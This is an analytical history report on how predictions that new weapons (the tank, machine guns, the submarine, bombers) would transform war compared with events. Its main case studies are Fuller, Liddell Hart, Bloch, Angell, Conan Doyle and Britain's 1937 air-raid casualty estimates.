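# Predictions that new technology would transform war, and how they turned out

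## What does it mean to say that a technology will transform war?

Since the nineteenth century, soldiers, engineers, scientists and novelists have repeatedly predicted that a new weapon would change war completely. They have said this of the machine gun, the bomber, poison gas, the atomic bomb, the guided missile, malicious software and the drone, and many people now say it of artificial intelligence. Some expected short wars, others expected wars that nobody could win, and a fair number thought that war itself would stop. Governments have bought weapons and planned evacuations partly because of such predictions, so it matters how often they come true.

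Checking them is awkward, because "transform war" can mean at least four different things:

- A capability forecast is a prediction that a weapon or system will exist and work by some date.
- A battlefield forecast is a prediction about what the weapon will do in combat, such as how many people it will kill or which older weapons it will displace.
- An outcome forecast is a prediction that the weapon will decide who wins, or how long wars last.
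- A political forecast is a prediction that the weapon will change whether states go to war at all.

Each prediction on this list depends on more than the one before it. Whether a tank can be built and made to work depends on physics and a budget. What tanks do in combat also depends on the enemy, who will look for a countermeasure (anything that reduces a weapon's effect, such as a minefield, a gas mask or the threat of retaliation). Who wins also depends on industry, allies, geography and generalship, and whether governments fight at all also depends on what their leaders want and fear. If, for illustration, each step has a 70% chance of holding when the previous one holds, the chance that all four hold is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%. A later step can sometimes hold when an earlier one fails, since a weapon that doesn't work can still deter a government that believes it does. But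 an author who understands engines very well can easily be right that a tank will work and still be wrong about whether it will prevent war.

### The tank between the wars

The tank is a good test case because two well-known writers, J.F.C. Fuller and Basil Liddell Hart, made all four kinds of forecast about it, and a major war followed within twenty years. Fuller was a senior staff officer of the British Tank Corps in the First World War. Liddell Hart was a British infantry captain who became a military journalist.

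Fuller made bold forecasts about what tanks would be able to do. In 1920 he saw no reason why, in four or five years, ships could not carry tanks across an ocean and launch them into the sea off an enemy coast. He also expected that within about fifty years a tank would be able to enter the water at Calais before dawn and reach London for an early lunch. Allied ships launched swimming tanks off Normandy in June 1944, so Fuller was right about the kind of machine, but his first date was about twenty years too early.

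Both men expected tanks to drive past the enemy's troops and paralyse the headquarters behind them. Liddell Hart (1925), in *Paris, or The Future of War*, compared tanks to heavy cavalry and wanted armies to mass them against communications and command centres. He argued that infantry could not hurt a fast tank, and so had a future in mobile war only as "caretakers" of fixed positions. He thought field guns would have almost no chance against massed tanks. He also expected poison gas to make the older arms obsolete, because a man in a full protective suit can hardly move, while a tank can carry its own air.

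Fuller put numbers on a similar idea. According to a summary of his book *On Future Warfare* that the *Manawatu Herald* printed as *War of the Future* (1928), he expected the army of 1946 to consist of 60,000 officers and men with 2,000 fighting machines, able to advance 100 miles a day. A reviewer in The Spectator (1928) took Fuller to be promising, as a result, smaller, more professional armies and less slaughter.

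In May 1940, German armoured divisions broke through the French line at Sedan on the 13th and 14th and reached the English Channel on the 20th. France fell within six weeks. The forecast of a deep thrust against command and supply had described how tanks could beat an army about as accurately as military forecasts ever do.

Tanks explain little of Germany's victory in the west in 1940. The Allies had roughly 4,200, counting some still on their way from Britain, against about 2,400 German ones. Many of the German tanks were light models, the smallest of which carried only machine guns. The historian Adam Tooze, in *Germany's new form of war*, calls the purely technological explanation a myth that was already circulating that summer. The Germans took a very high risk by concentrating their forces. They had also fitted their tanks with radios, on the orders of the armoured commander Heinz Guderian,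 while the French were short of them. Quarterly Review's *Victory in the West 1940* treats this difference as decisive in fast-moving battles. Light anti-tank guns of the 1920s and 1930s could pierce most tanks then in service, according to the defence website 19FortyFive, and much of the US Army's leadership had dismissed the tank for that reason. Germany won the campaign despite losing more than 800 tanks, about a third of its starting force.

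The rest of the battlefield forecast did badly. Most German soldiers in 1940 walked, and horses pulled most of their guns and wagons. Infantry and artillery did much of the fighting until 1945, the major armies numbered in the millions, and nobody used gas as a standard battlefield weapon in Europe. The outcome forecast was also wrong, at least for the war as a whole. Tanks helped Germany defeat France in weeks, but the war in Europe lasted over five and a half years, longer than the First World War, and killed far more people. One reason is that Germany's opponents learned to use tanks as Germany had. By 1945 the Soviet, British and American armoured divisions outmatched the German ones, according to a Hoover Institution essay on armour.

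Fuller's political forecast was his most ambitious and least accurate. He thought machines would make resistance so hopeless, and retribution so terrible, that small wars would disappear and great ones would become rarer. He believed a mechanised police force of 20,000 to 25,000 men could replace 225,000 British and Indian troops in India and keep order with certainty. A reviewer in The Spectator (1920) knew less about tanks than Fuller but made the better prediction, doubting his general argument and reasoning that a nation set on war thinks about the harm it will do and seldom about the harm it will suffer.

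Liddell Hart complicated his own record by changing his mind. By 1937, according to a review in VQR, an American quarterly, he held that machine guns had made defence supreme and that an attack would almost certainly break down. After the fall of France, The Spectator's *A Word in Season* (1940) reported that the public thought events had refuted him, but added that he could fairly complain that readers had ignored his qualifications. A later reviewer in The Spectator (1989) supported him more strongly, arguing that he had come to see that armoured thrusts would fail against an adequately prepared defence, and that they would have failed in 1940 had the French been physically and morally ready. That may well be true, but it makes the forecast hard to disprove, since any breakthrough can then count as evidence that the defence was not adequately prepared.

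### Fifty years of announcing that the tank is finished

People have also been predicting the tank's disappearance for almost as long as it has existed. Fuller recalled that after the tank attack at Cambrai in 1917, soldiers said the tank's day had already passed. Henkin observes in *Big Three Revisited* that hardly any other weapon has been declared obsolete so soon after its first use.

The best-known verdict dates from October 1973, when Egyptian infantry destroyed large numbers of Israeli tanks in the first days of the Yom Kippur War. They used the Sagger, a Soviet guided missile that one man could carry. According to The National Interest's *Kings of the Battlefield No More* (2016), critics then announced the death of the tank, asking why armies should pay for vehicles that a single infantryman could destroy with a cheap weapon. A Hoover Institution account instead attributes the losses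 to Israel's neglect of combined arms, the use of tanks, infantry, artillery and aircraft to protect one another, after its easy victories in 1967. Once the Israelis had improvised that cooperation, they fought their way across the Suez Canal. More than four decades later, the United States, Russia, Germany, Britain and Israel were all still fielding tanks, as The National Interest's *Tanks* noted.

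The argument that tanks are obsolete returned in 2022, when videos of burning Russian tanks spread from Ukraine. Lee (2022), in *The Tank Is Not Obsolete*, disputed it using loss data from Oryx, a website that counts wrecks from photographs. Of the 994 Russian tanks listed, crews had abandoned at least 340. Lee thought the true share might be as high as half, because Ukrainian soldiers destroyed some tanks they found empty. More than half of the losses came in the first 50 days, when Russian units were advancing with too little fuel, warning and infantry. Missile strikes made better videos, but artillery did more of the killing, according to a Ukrainian adviser.

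Lee's most useful point is that a weapon can become much easier to destroy without becoming obsolete, because it may still be the best thing available for its job. If armies gave up tanks, they would have to attack in more thinly armoured vehicles and would lose more people. Both Russia and Ukraine were trying to get more tanks, which is evidence against the idea that tanks had become useless. However, the count ends in September 2022, before small explosive drones had spread along the whole front, and Business Insider reported that large tank operations have been rare in Ukraine. The evidence is good against the claim that missiles had made the tank obsolete by 2022, but it shows much less about how tanks fare against very large numbers of drones.

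### Revolutions in military affairs

Scholars use the term "revolution in military affairs" (RMA) for the largest changes in how wars are fought, produced by new technology together with new organisation and doctrine (an army's agreed principles for using its forces). The American strategist Andrew Krepinevich's 1994 definition requires new technology in a significant number of systems, new operational concepts and adapted organisations, which together fundamentally alter the conduct of conflict. This definition leaves a lot of room for disagreement about which changes are fundamental.

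Hundley (1999) proposed a sharper test in *Past Revolutions, Future Transformations*, a study for the research institute RAND. A development is a revolution in military affairs (RMA) if it makes a core competency of a dominant military power obsolete or irrelevant, or if it creates a new core competency in a new dimension of warfare. A core competency is a basic ability on which a force's other capabilities rest. Armoured warfare passes this test. The French army of 1940 was a dominant power whose core competency was holding prepared positions with infantry and artillery, and the German method made that ability irrelevant. The Germans combined the tank, the two-way radio and the dive bomber with a doctrine of deep penetration and a new organisation, the panzer division. France had better tanks but spread them through the army to support the infantry.

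Hundley also found that these revolutions are often slow. The main technical work on the machine gun was complete by the 1870s, about forty years before it changed land warfare in Europe. Failed revolutions, such as nuclear-powered military aircraft, are probably as common as successful ones.

*Technological Optimism and the Imagined Future*, by Regens, Uttley and Vandepeer, offers a third criterion. It calls a technology transformative if it rapidly replaces the existing way of doing things, and disruptive if it disturbs the existing way without immediately destroying it. Reviewing a century of war, it concludes that most new military technologies have been only disruptive. Its example of disruption is Germany's 1941 invasion of the Soviet Union, whose devastating early success did not bring strategic victory. Hundley's test counts much the same German way of fighting as a revolution. The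 two assessments differ mainly because Hundley considers what happened on the battlefield, while Regens and colleagues consider who won the war.

### Why the predictions are hard to score

Loose wording is the most common problem. Regens and colleagues credit Liddell Hart with correctly identifying the importance of aircraft, tanks and submarines, and say he was wrong about gas. But "importance" is an easy standard, and his specific claims about infantry and field guns would fail a stricter test. Even a careful definition can be applied inconsistently. Hundley cites American stealth aircraft and guided bombs in the 1991 Gulf War as a recent example of a revolution in military affairs (RMA) giving its first user an immediate advantage, but a few pages later he says it is too soon to tell whether the changes then under way amounted to a true RMA.

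Many forecasts have no date. Liddell Hart wrote that a "longer period" must pass before tanks absorbed the older arms, a forecast that can't be proved wrong however long we wait. Fuller's prediction of an army of 60,000 men by 1946 was worse but more useful, because anyone can check it.

A self-defeating forecast is one that leads people to act in time to stop the predicted event. If a government hears that bombing will kill a million people and therefore builds shelters, a low death toll doesn't show that the estimate was foolish. The claim that missiles had finished the tank is partly self-defeating. It might have come true if armies had gone on sending tanks forward alone, but the alarm of 1973 gave them a reason to stop. People who were simply wrong can also use this excuse, so it needs evidence that somebody responded to the forecast and that the response made the difference. Forecasts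 can also help bring about what they predict. German observers watched British tank manoeuvres on Salisbury Plain in 1926 and, by Hundley's account, took the idea of mobile armoured warfare home with them.

Other weapons never get a proper test. Fuller complained that theories of war are very hard to check in peacetime because war, like surgery, needs victims to practise on. Many French, British and German generals kept doubting massed armour until Guderian had broken through. The problem is worst for nuclear weapons. Albright (2012) says that people keep forecasting despite a history of failure and a lack of data on modern war, and quotes the strategist Bernard Brodie, who thought change had carried the world "far beyond any historical experience with war".

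The errors that people usually quote are not a fair sample of expert predictions. Hundley reprints a page of them to show that military experts can't always foresee the future, including Field Marshal Haig's description of the machine gun as "grossly overrated". They come from a 1984 collection by Christopher Cerf and Victor Navasky, which has more than 300 pages of experts being wrong. A book that leaves out correct predictions can't show how often experts fail, and funny dismissals are more likely to be included than dull overestimates. Not every prediction on the list was entirely wrong, either. Marshal Pétain appears for saying in 1939 that tanks, which some people expected to shorten wars, were strikingly incapable. He was disastrously wrong about the coming campaign in France, but the war lasted six years, which gives some support to his doubt that tanks would shorten wars. A few researchers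 have avoided the selection problem by collecting forecasts first and grading all of them afterwards.

In the rest of this report, a forecast is accurate if the event happened at the level the author was writing about, by the date given, and at roughly the predicted size (within a factor of two or so, where there was a number). If the author gave no date, the test is the next large war in which the weapon was available. A forecast that was right at one level does not count as accurate at another. If the author attached a condition, such as "unless we build shelters", and the condition did not hold, the forecast is untested. If the author predicted the event flatly and a countermeasure stopped it, the forecast is inaccurate, because the author should have anticipated the enemy's response. A change that forecasters ruled out or never mentioned, but which happened anyway, is a false negative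 and counts against them as much as a failed prediction.

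## Did industrial weapons make war impossible, as some predicted before 1914?

In the second half of the nineteenth century, armies acquired the machine gun, the magazine rifle (which fires several shots before it needs reloading), smokeless powder and quick-firing artillery. Several people argued that such weapons would reduce or end war. The inventors among them made the argument in a sentence or two, but the Warsaw banker Ivan Bloch spent eight years trying to prove it.

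### What the inventors claimed

Richard Gatling, who designed a hand-cranked machine gun in 1862, made the fairly modest claim that it would largely remove the need for big armies, because one man could do the fighting of a hundred. The earliest source is an 1877 letter to a friend, quoted by HistoryNet, in which he recalled watching troops leave Indianapolis in 1861 and seeing the sick and dead return, most of them victims of disease. He wrote it fifteen years after the invention, so it is weak evidence of what he intended at the time. Also in 1877, his company was trying to sell guns to an American railway after a wave of strikes, according to a letter reproduced in *One Gatling with a full supply of ammunition, can clear a street* (2013). Armies later grew enormously, so the forecast was wrong.

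Alfred Nobel, the Swedish manufacturer of dynamite, told the Austrian peace campaigner Bertha von Suttner that his factories might end war before her congresses did, because civilised nations would disband their troops once two armies could destroy each other in a second. The writer Evan Andrews dates this to a letter of 1890, while *Advocate of War or Promoter of Peace?* presents it as something Nobel reportedly said aloud. No weapon of 1914 came close to giving armies that power, so the First World War didn't test his prediction. Quotewise's *Alfred Nobel* page has a similar line about dynamite bringing peace sooner than a thousand conventions, but it gives no letter or date, so the line should be treated as untraced.

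The same goes for the popular story that Hiram Maxim, who built the first fully automatic machine gun in the 1880s, said it would make war impossible. Maxim did recall getting commercial advice. American Heritage's *Hiram Maxim* gives one version, in which an American told him in 1881 that he could make a pile of money by helping Europeans cut each other's throats more easily.

The Spectator's *Invention and War* (1908) complained that people kept repeating the idea that new weapons would make war impossible "with so little support from experience".

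### Bloch's argument

Bloch's *Is War Now Impossible?* (1899) is the English abridgement of *The Future of War*, published in Russian in six volumes in 1898. The abridgement opens with a long interview by the journalist W.T. Stead, in which Bloch explains his argument step by step.

Bloch started with firepower. A soldier could fire twelve times as many shots a minute as in 1870. Bloch rated the rifle then in service as five times as deadly as the French rifle of 1870, and expected the next one to be forty times as deadly. The Spectator's reviewer saw no reason to doubt this. Bloch's artillery figures were less reliable. He cited experts who thought French guns had become 116 times as deadly since 1870, then calculated a figure of 12 to 15 for a typical battery. Smokeless powder also helped the defender, because smoke no longer gave away a hidden rifleman. Bloch estimated that 100 men in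 a trench could hit 336 out of 400 attackers as they crossed 300 yards of open ground, and that an attacker would need to outnumber the defence by eight to one.

Bloch therefore predicted that everyone would dig in, and that the spade would be as indispensable as the rifle. The two sides would face each other across a belt about a thousand paces wide that nobody could cross alive. Generals would try to attack at first, suffer terrible losses and give up attacking for good, leaving a long stalemate. He cited Helmuth von Moltke, the Prussian chief of staff who had beaten France in 1870–71, for the view that such a war would take at least two years to decide.

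Bloch thought the last part of his argument, about civilians, was the most important. A war among the five main continental powers would put ten million men under arms. At eight shillings a day each, they would cost about £1.46 billion a year, more than all of Europe's wars between 1815 and 1878 combined. Without foreign wheat, Germany would have lacked bread for 102 days of 1895. He expected credit to collapse, food prices to double, and hungry city dwellers to turn on their governments. He concluded that a great war would be suicidal, so no nation would willingly start one.

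| Bloch's forecast | What happened in 1914–18 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Firepower favours the defence and armies dig in | Trenches ran from the Swiss border to the North Sea by the end of 1914 | Right in the west, less so in the east |
| A well-defended fortress takes at least 120 days to capture | German heavy guns took Liège in under two weeks | Wrong |
| Armies of millions are unmanageable, and become mobs once their officers die | Railways moved millions of men in days, and armies replaced their officers | Wrong |
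| Generals abandon the attack after the first slaughters | They kept attacking for four years | Wrong |
| The war lasts two years or more | It lasted more than four | Right |
| States cannot pay for it | They borrowed, taxed and printed money | Wrong |
| Hunger and strain bring revolution | Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary collapsed; Britain, France and Italy did not | Right for some states |
| Neither side can win on the battlefield | The Allies defeated the German army in 1918 | Wrong |

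The forecast in the first row is very impressive. The literary scholar Charles Gannon, whose 2005 assessment accompanies extracts from Bloch's *Modern weapons and modern war* (1900), calls his forecast of the Western Front almost flawless. Bloch may even have been too cautious. When Stead asked whether every battlefield would come to resemble the siege of Sebastopol, with each army approaching through trenches, Bloch replied that this was perhaps putting it too strongly. *The Great War* (2016) describes the result much as he had, with the spade as important as the gun. But it also reports that about three million men and 850,000 horses went west in 11,000 trainloads within a few days of mobilisation, which counts against him.

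I think most of the failures in the table happened because Bloch expected weapons to improve but assumed people and institutions would stay the same.

Bloch assumed that generals would stop attacking if they could not cross the fire zone. Instead they looked for countermeasures, including longer bombardments, gas, tanks and small infantry groups that slipped between strongpoints, and by 1918 these were enough to break trench lines. He also assumed that governments would run out of money, but they could compel people to lend, work and go hungry for much longer than he expected. He was wrong, too, about which countries would collapse first. He told Stead that Russia could bear a war better than its neighbours because it grew its own food, although, as Sapper notes in *Overcoming War* (2008), he predicted revolution there too. In 1917 Russia had grain but could not get enough of it to its cities.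 Bloch had told Stead that moving food by rail in wartime would be difficult in both Russia and Germany, but he still expected Russia to cope better.

His political forecast is harder to judge. Stead objected that Bloch's argument assumed people would make war, so war must be possible. Bloch answered that he meant impossible "except at the price of suicide", and he admitted in his preface that war might still break out against the wishes of those fighting it. With that qualification, the outbreak of war in 1914 doesn't refute him. But he also said flatly that there would be no war in the future, and he made one prediction that could be checked, that a great war would not start until the harvest was in. The war started at the beginning of August, before the harvest was finished, and the French government had to ask women to bring in the rest of the crops.

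### Norman Angell did not say that war was impossible

The journalist Norman Angell is often grouped with Bloch as someone whom the outbreak of war in 1914 proved foolish. In *The Great Illusion*, Angell (1910) argued that conquest does not pay because modern wealth depends on credit and contracts. A conqueror who seizes property destroys much of its value and harms his own banks and customers. If he leaves the property alone, its owners keep it and he gains nothing. When Germany annexed Alsace in 1871, for example, no individual German acquired Alsatian property as spoils. As evidence that a country's wealth does not depend on its army, Angell noted that Belgian three per cent bonds stood at 96 and German ones at 82, even though Germany had the stronger army.

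The bond argument is weaker than it looks, since the great powers had guaranteed Belgium's neutrality and Belgium's creditors were relying partly on other countries' armies. Germany also took coal, machinery and forced labour from Belgium during the war, so conquest can yield something, but Angell has the better case that it does not yield enough to cover the cost of a great war. The Doughboy Foundation's *In 1909 a best selling book predicted WWI would never happen* puts the cost of the war at $208 billion. Bloch's estimate for maintaining the armies would have come to about a seventh of that over the same period, though it covered fewer countries and left out most other expenses.

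The same page misreports Angell in its headline, though its text quotes the historian Howard Weinroth's correction of that mistake. In his preface to the 1913 edition, Angell wrote that his argument "is not that war is impossible, but that it is futile". He thought the danger of war would shrink if Europeans came to accept this. They didn't, so his political forecast is untested.

### Did the generals expect a short war?

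Bloch thought a long war was unaffordable and therefore impossible, but a general could accept the premise and conclude that the war had to be short. Alfred von Schlieffen, the former chief of the German General Staff, made a similar argument in 1909, saying that armies had to win quickly because countries that depended on uninterrupted trade and industry could not sustain a long war. Germany's plan in 1914 was to defeat France in about six weeks and then turn on Russia.

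Historians disagree about how far officers expected a short war. L.L. Farrar's *The Short-War Illusion* (1973) gave its name to the older view, that they did. In the 1990s Stig Förster argued that the leaders of the German staff had for decades expected a long war. The elder Moltke warned the German parliament in 1890 that the next war might last seven or thirty years. His nephew, who commanded the army in 1914, told the Kaiser in 1905 that a war with France would be a long struggle that would exhaust Germany even if it won. In Britain, Lord Kitchener told the cabinet in August 1914 to prepare for at least three years of war.

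However, armies prepared as if the war would be short. All the main armies ran low on shells within months, a possibility Stead had suggested to Bloch and Bloch had dismissed. Bloch also describes a French minister who appointed economists to study how the country would feed itself in wartime, then suspended the inquiry when the military objected. These facts are compatible with Förster's evidence. Men who feared a long war could still plan for a short one because they saw no way to win a long one. But Förster's evidence mostly concerns a few men at the top of one army, so it doesn't show how many ordinary officers expected to be home by winter.

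### Wells, Conan Doyle and the submarine

The novelist H.G. Wells predicted what machines would do in battle better than most professionals did. In *Anticipations* (1901) he expected the side that won control of the air to see its enemy while the enemy fought blind, which describes well how aircraft directed artillery from 1915. In his story *The Land Ironclads* (1903), armoured vehicles crossed trenches and routed the riflemen in them, thirteen years before the first tanks did so. In *The War in the Air* (1908) he imagined airships wrecking cities without being able to hold them. He was much worse at political forecasting, and called the conflict of 1914 "the war that will end war".

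Wells also underestimated the submarine. In *Anticipations* he could imagine it only suffocating its crew and sinking. Engineers had resolved this technical doubt by 1914, when German submarines with diesel engines had a range of about 3,000 miles. It was still unclear what navies would be willing to do with them.

In Arthur Conan Doyle's story "Danger!", published in The Strand Magazine in July 1914, a small country called Norland is at war with Britain and sends eight submarines to sink merchant ships without regard to law or flag. The price of wheat nearly doubles, crowds riot for bread, and Britain makes peace after about five weeks. Price (1996), in *Danger! Conan Doyle and the Submarine*, describes the replies from naval experts that the magazine printed with the story. Admiral Penrose Fitzgerald did not think any civilised nation would torpedo defenceless merchant ships. Another respondent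 expected a captain who tried it to be shot by his own side. Admiral Henderson, quoted in the BBC's *Arthur Conan Doyle's eerie vision of the future of war*, was sure that nobody would sink neutral vessels. One admiral compared the story to Jules Verne, but the writer Arnold White thought Conan Doyle had found Britain's weakest point.

Fitzgerald and Henderson objected on grounds of law and decency. Under the existing rules, a warship had to stop and search a merchant ship before deciding what to do with it. A submarine that surfaced to do this exposed itself to gunfire, and it had no spare men to sail a captured ship and no room for prisoners. Submarines could therefore hardly obey the rules and still be very effective against trade. The admirals assumed that a desperate government would still obey the rules.

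Experts did raise technical doubts about using submarines against battleships. The naval writer Fred Jane, in Press' *Opinions of Experts* (1914), thought submarines were too slow and too low in the water to make the big warship obsolete. Those doubts held up better. Submarines sank some large warships but had little effect at Jutland in 1916, the only major battle between the British and German battle fleets.

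Germany declared the waters around Britain a war zone in February 1915. In May a submarine sank the liner Lusitania, killing 1,198 people, 128 of them American. Germany then restricted its attacks, but returned to sinking merchant ships without warning in February 1917. By April, according to Price, submarines were sinking one in four ships that entered the zone, and Britain had about six weeks' food left. Convoys, introduced from May, and American help kept Britain supplied. Henderson was wrong that nobody would sink neutral ships, but right that doing so would backfire, since it helped bring the United States into the war.

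Conan Doyle was therefore right about how the fighting would go but wrong about its outcome. Eight submarines were far too few, and five weeks was far too short. He recommended a Channel tunnel and more home-grown food but did not anticipate the convoy, which navies had used against Napoleon. German newspapers credited him with inventing Germany's strategy, but his biographer Daniel Stashower considers that unlikely and thinks the claim made good propaganda. Conan Doyle had made a better, less dramatic forecast in an article of February 1913, when he doubted that submarines could cut off most of Britain's supplies but expected them to raise prices and cause privation.

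## Why did Britain expect 600,000 deaths from air raids?

In 1937 the Committee of Imperial Defence, which coordinated British military planning, assumed that a sixty-day air attack might kill 600,000 people and injure 1,200,000. Enemy action actually killed about 60,000 civilians in Britain during the entire Second World War. The social researcher Richard Titmuss went through thousands of government papers for *Problems of Social Policy* (1950), a volume of the official history of the war. He recorded how officials arrived at their figure, so almost every step can be checked.

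### Fifty casualties per ton

In the First World War, German airships and aeroplanes dropped about 300 tons of bombs on Britain and caused 4,820 casualties (killed and injured), or 16 per ton. The rate in London was much higher, at 52 per ton for sixteen night raids by aeroplanes and 121 for two day raids. Titmuss's first chapter, *The Expected Attack*, reports that in 1924 the Air Staff, the senior planners of the Royal Air Force, thought it "fair to assume" fifty casualties per ton in densely populated areas, a third of them deaths. That figure may have seemed moderate compared with the 121 per ton in the day raids.

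The estimate rested on very little evidence. In *The Expected Consequences*, Titmuss shows that the Air Staff calculated a rate of casualties per ton by dividing 1,088 casualties from sixteen raids by an estimated 21 tons of bombs. A later official history gave about 24.5 tons, which lowers the rate to about 45. One bomb caused 123 of the casualties when it hit a printing works in Long Acre where people were sheltering in the basement. British anti-aircraft shells caused another 130, and a rush to a shelter in the East End caused 28. Air raids do lead to accidents like these last two, but there is no reason to expect them to increase in proportion to the tonnage dropped. Without the shells and the rush, and with the higher tonnage, the rate is 930 ÷ 24.5, or about 38 per ton. The Air Staff also assumed that a third of casualties would die, although only a quarter had died in those raids.

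Even a well-measured rate would not have stayed constant. A heavy attack kills some people, puts others in hospital and drives many more away, so the next ton of bombs falls among fewer people.

By 1937 most senior officials in the civil departments no longer knew where the figure of fifty casualties per ton of bombs had come from. They went on multiplying it by whatever tonnage the Air Staff supplied, and the Ministry of Health was in no position to challenge the Air Staff's estimates. Those estimates kept growing. In 1922 Lord Balfour, then chairing the Committee of Imperial Defence, spoke of 75 tons a day falling on London. The Air Staff estimated 150 tons a day in 1934 and 644 in 1937, with a possible 3,500 tons on the first day. To reach 644, the Air Staff assumed that Germany had 1,710 bombers able to carry 2,250 tons a day and that a third of them would attack France, then reduced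 the total to allow for losses, weather and British defences.

The 1937 estimate of 1.8 million casualties fits this method. At fifty casualties per ton, it requires 36,000 tons of bombs, or 600 tons a day for sixty days. The Ministry of Health made a similar calculation and found that it might need 1 million to 2.8 million hospital beds. The Home Office calculated that coffins would take 20 million square feet of timber a month, and considered using mass graves and lime instead.

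The Spanish Civil War then raised the estimate of casualties per ton of bombs. In March 1938 several raids on Barcelona reportedly caused 3,000 casualties with 42 tons of bombs, and the Home Office's Air Raid Precautions Department adopted a rate of 72 casualties per ton. About 1,000 of the Barcelona casualties had died. The department arbitrarily split the rest equally between badly and slightly injured, so it assumed each ton would kill 24 people, seriously injure 24 and slightly injure 24. The scientist J.B.S. Haldane publicly used much the same evidence. Time's *Last Trumpet* quotes him comparing the 71 tons that German aeroplanes dropped on England in 1917–18 with 41 tons on Barcelona.

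About six months after adopting the figure of 72 casualties per ton, the Home Office received figures for almost the whole of the war in Barcelona, where 730 tons of bombs had caused an average of 17.2 casualties per ton, including 3.5 deaths. This would have been an excellent forecast for the London region, where each ton killed an average of 3.7 people and injured 12.6 between January and May 1941, a total of 16.3 casualties. Titmuss could not tell from the files whether all the officials concerned had seen the new figures, or what they made of them.

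### Tonnage, timing and rate

Planners expected the attack when war broke out, but heavy raids on London did not begin until a year later, in September 1940, after Germany had captured airfields much closer to Britain. During 1940 the Germans dropped almost exactly the weight of bombs that the 1937 estimate implied for two months, so the two are easy to compare. The figures for 1940 below come from two appendices to Titmuss's history, *Weight of Bombs dropped on the United Kingdom during 1939–45* and *Civilian Casualties in Gt. Britain caused by enemy action during 1939–45*.

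| | 1937 estimate, for sixty days | What happened in 1940 |
|---|---|---|
| Tons of bombs | 36,000 (implied) | 34,870 |
| Killed | 600,000 | 23,767 |
| Injured | 1,200,000 | 84,549 |
| Casualties per ton | 50 | 3.1 |

For the same weight of bombs, the estimate of deaths was too high by a factor of about 25. Roughly, this is the product of three errors:

- The casualty rate in large cities was too high by a factor of about three. Titmuss's chapter *Arithmetic of Stress* puts the real rate in night raids on London and other large cities at 15 to 20 per ton.
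- The estimate applied a big-city rate to every ton, which overstated casualties by a further factor of five or six. Many bombs fell on small towns, airfields and open country. Even within the London region, the rate ran from about 20 per ton in crowded districts to 2.9 where fewer than five people lived on each acre.
- The share of casualties who died was about 22%, when the planners had assumed 33%, which adds a factor of 1.5.

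The Air Staff misjudged how soon and how fast the bombs would come, but did not overestimate their total weight in the long run. About 57,000 tons had fallen by the end of 1941, over 50% more than the 1937 estimate assumed, and had killed about 43,700 people. But Germany entered the Battle of Britain with about 840 serviceable bombers, half the number in the 1937 calculation. *Tons of High Explosive aimed at United Kingdom Cities*, an official table compiled from German sources, lists 57 major night raids on London up to 14 November 1940, averaging about 240 tons each. The most the Germans claimed to have dropped in one day was 1,184 tons, a third of the feared 3,500.

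These tonnages are uncertain because British observers could not count every bomb, and German claims for seven heavy raids were 2.7 times the British estimates. If the German figures were right, each ton caused even fewer casualties, and the multiplier overstated the danger by even more.

The slower pace of the bombing may itself have saved lives. *The expected holocaust*, a post on the aviation history blog Airminded, says that local authorities and civilians coped better once they had been through a few raids. The post calculates that the most pessimistic official assumptions of the late 1930s, combined, implied more than two million people killed or seriously wounded in two months, 168,000 of them on the first day. It suggests that a sudden massive attack in September 1939 would probably have been considerably worse than the Blitz. That is plausible, but Germany didn't have the aircraft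 for such an attack.

### The panic that officials expected

In November 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former prime minister who was then a senior member of the government, told the House of Commons that "the bomber will always get through". He added that no power on earth could protect the man in the street from being bombed. His forecast was close to right for night raids in 1940, when German bombers reached London every night but one for about eleven weeks. By day, British fighters inflicted such heavy losses that the Germans turned mainly to night attacks. Many people also believed that the bombers which got through would break the country, but that depended on how civilians would behave.

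Winston Churchill told the Commons in 1934 that continuous bombing would drive at least three or four million people out of London into open country. Officials had similar fears. In 1924 a committee had concluded that the effect of raids on morale would be "out of all proportion greater" than the physical damage. Its main evidence was that more than 100,000 Londoners had sheltered in Underground stations night after night in the winter of 1917–18, and 300,000 on one occasion, because of perhaps half a dozen slow aircraft. This is weak evidence of panic, since going underground during a raid is sensible. Jones (2015), in *Air-raid casualties in the First World War*, also notes that the raids produced no sustained public campaign to end the war. Titmuss found little else in the files to support the fear of collapse except "instinctive opinion".

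The fear nevertheless shaped plans for years. In 1931 a committee on evacuation suggested a police cordon around London to stop people from fleeing in disorder. By 1938 the head of London's police wanted 17,000 regular troops and 20,000 reserve constables to control the exodus and prevent panic at stations.

In October 1938, eighteen psychiatrists signed a report to the Ministry of Health suggesting that psychiatric casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one. The government expected 1.2 million people to be injured, and Titmuss puts the implied psychiatric total at three to four million cases of acute panic, hysteria and other neurotic conditions in the first six months. The psychiatrists had mostly studied soldiers, and often only soldiers who had broken down. They reasoned that civilians, who had no training, uniform or discipline, would do worse. But Professor Mira, a psychiatrist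 in Barcelona who had seen the city bombed, told the ministry in May 1939 that he had seen no marked increase in neurosis.

Titmuss's *Argument of Strain* compares these forecasts with what happened. Fewer people with neurotic illnesses attended hospitals and clinics during the raids. The suicide rate among women in 1941 was a fifth below its pre-war level. Workers stayed away mainly when bombs had damaged their houses, and those who lost their homes for good took about six days off on average. Thousands of people in Plymouth, Hull and Merseyside walked out into the country each evening to sleep, but unless their houses were badly damaged they missed no more work than people who stayed at home. In November 1940 about six Londoners in ten were sleeping in their own homes, and only 13% were in public shelters or Underground stations.

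The expectation of bombing reduced London's population more than the bombing did. Greater London's population fell by about 1,444,000, or 17%, between mid-1939 and the end of that September, before any bombs had fallen on it. It fell by 914,000, or 12%, in the year that included the Blitz. The two populations are not quite the same, because some of the most nervous people had presumably left already and stayed away. Even in 1939, the official evacuation moved only 45% of the numbers expected, according to The Spectator (1950).

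In the first week of the Blitz, local leaders in West Ham, in the East End, lost their nerve and called for the evacuation of the whole borough. The Minister of Health offered transport to everyone in Silvertown, the borough's most exposed district, and about 2,900 people took it.

Later historians have questioned how well civilians coped psychologically. Jones, Woolven and colleagues (2004), in *Civilian Morale During the Second World War*, found little evidence that admissions for mental illness rose appreciably, but left open whether distress showed up as stomach trouble and other physical complaints. Admissions may also understate distress because civilians had little to gain from going into hospital. Croft (2016), who studied wartime hospitals, clinics, bombed areas and factories, found that doctors disagreed about how much neurosis there was, and argues that official policy helped create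 the story of a war with few psychological casualties. These are good reasons to doubt that bombing did no psychological harm, but not to think that the predicted millions of acute cases occurred, since those would have been very hard to miss.

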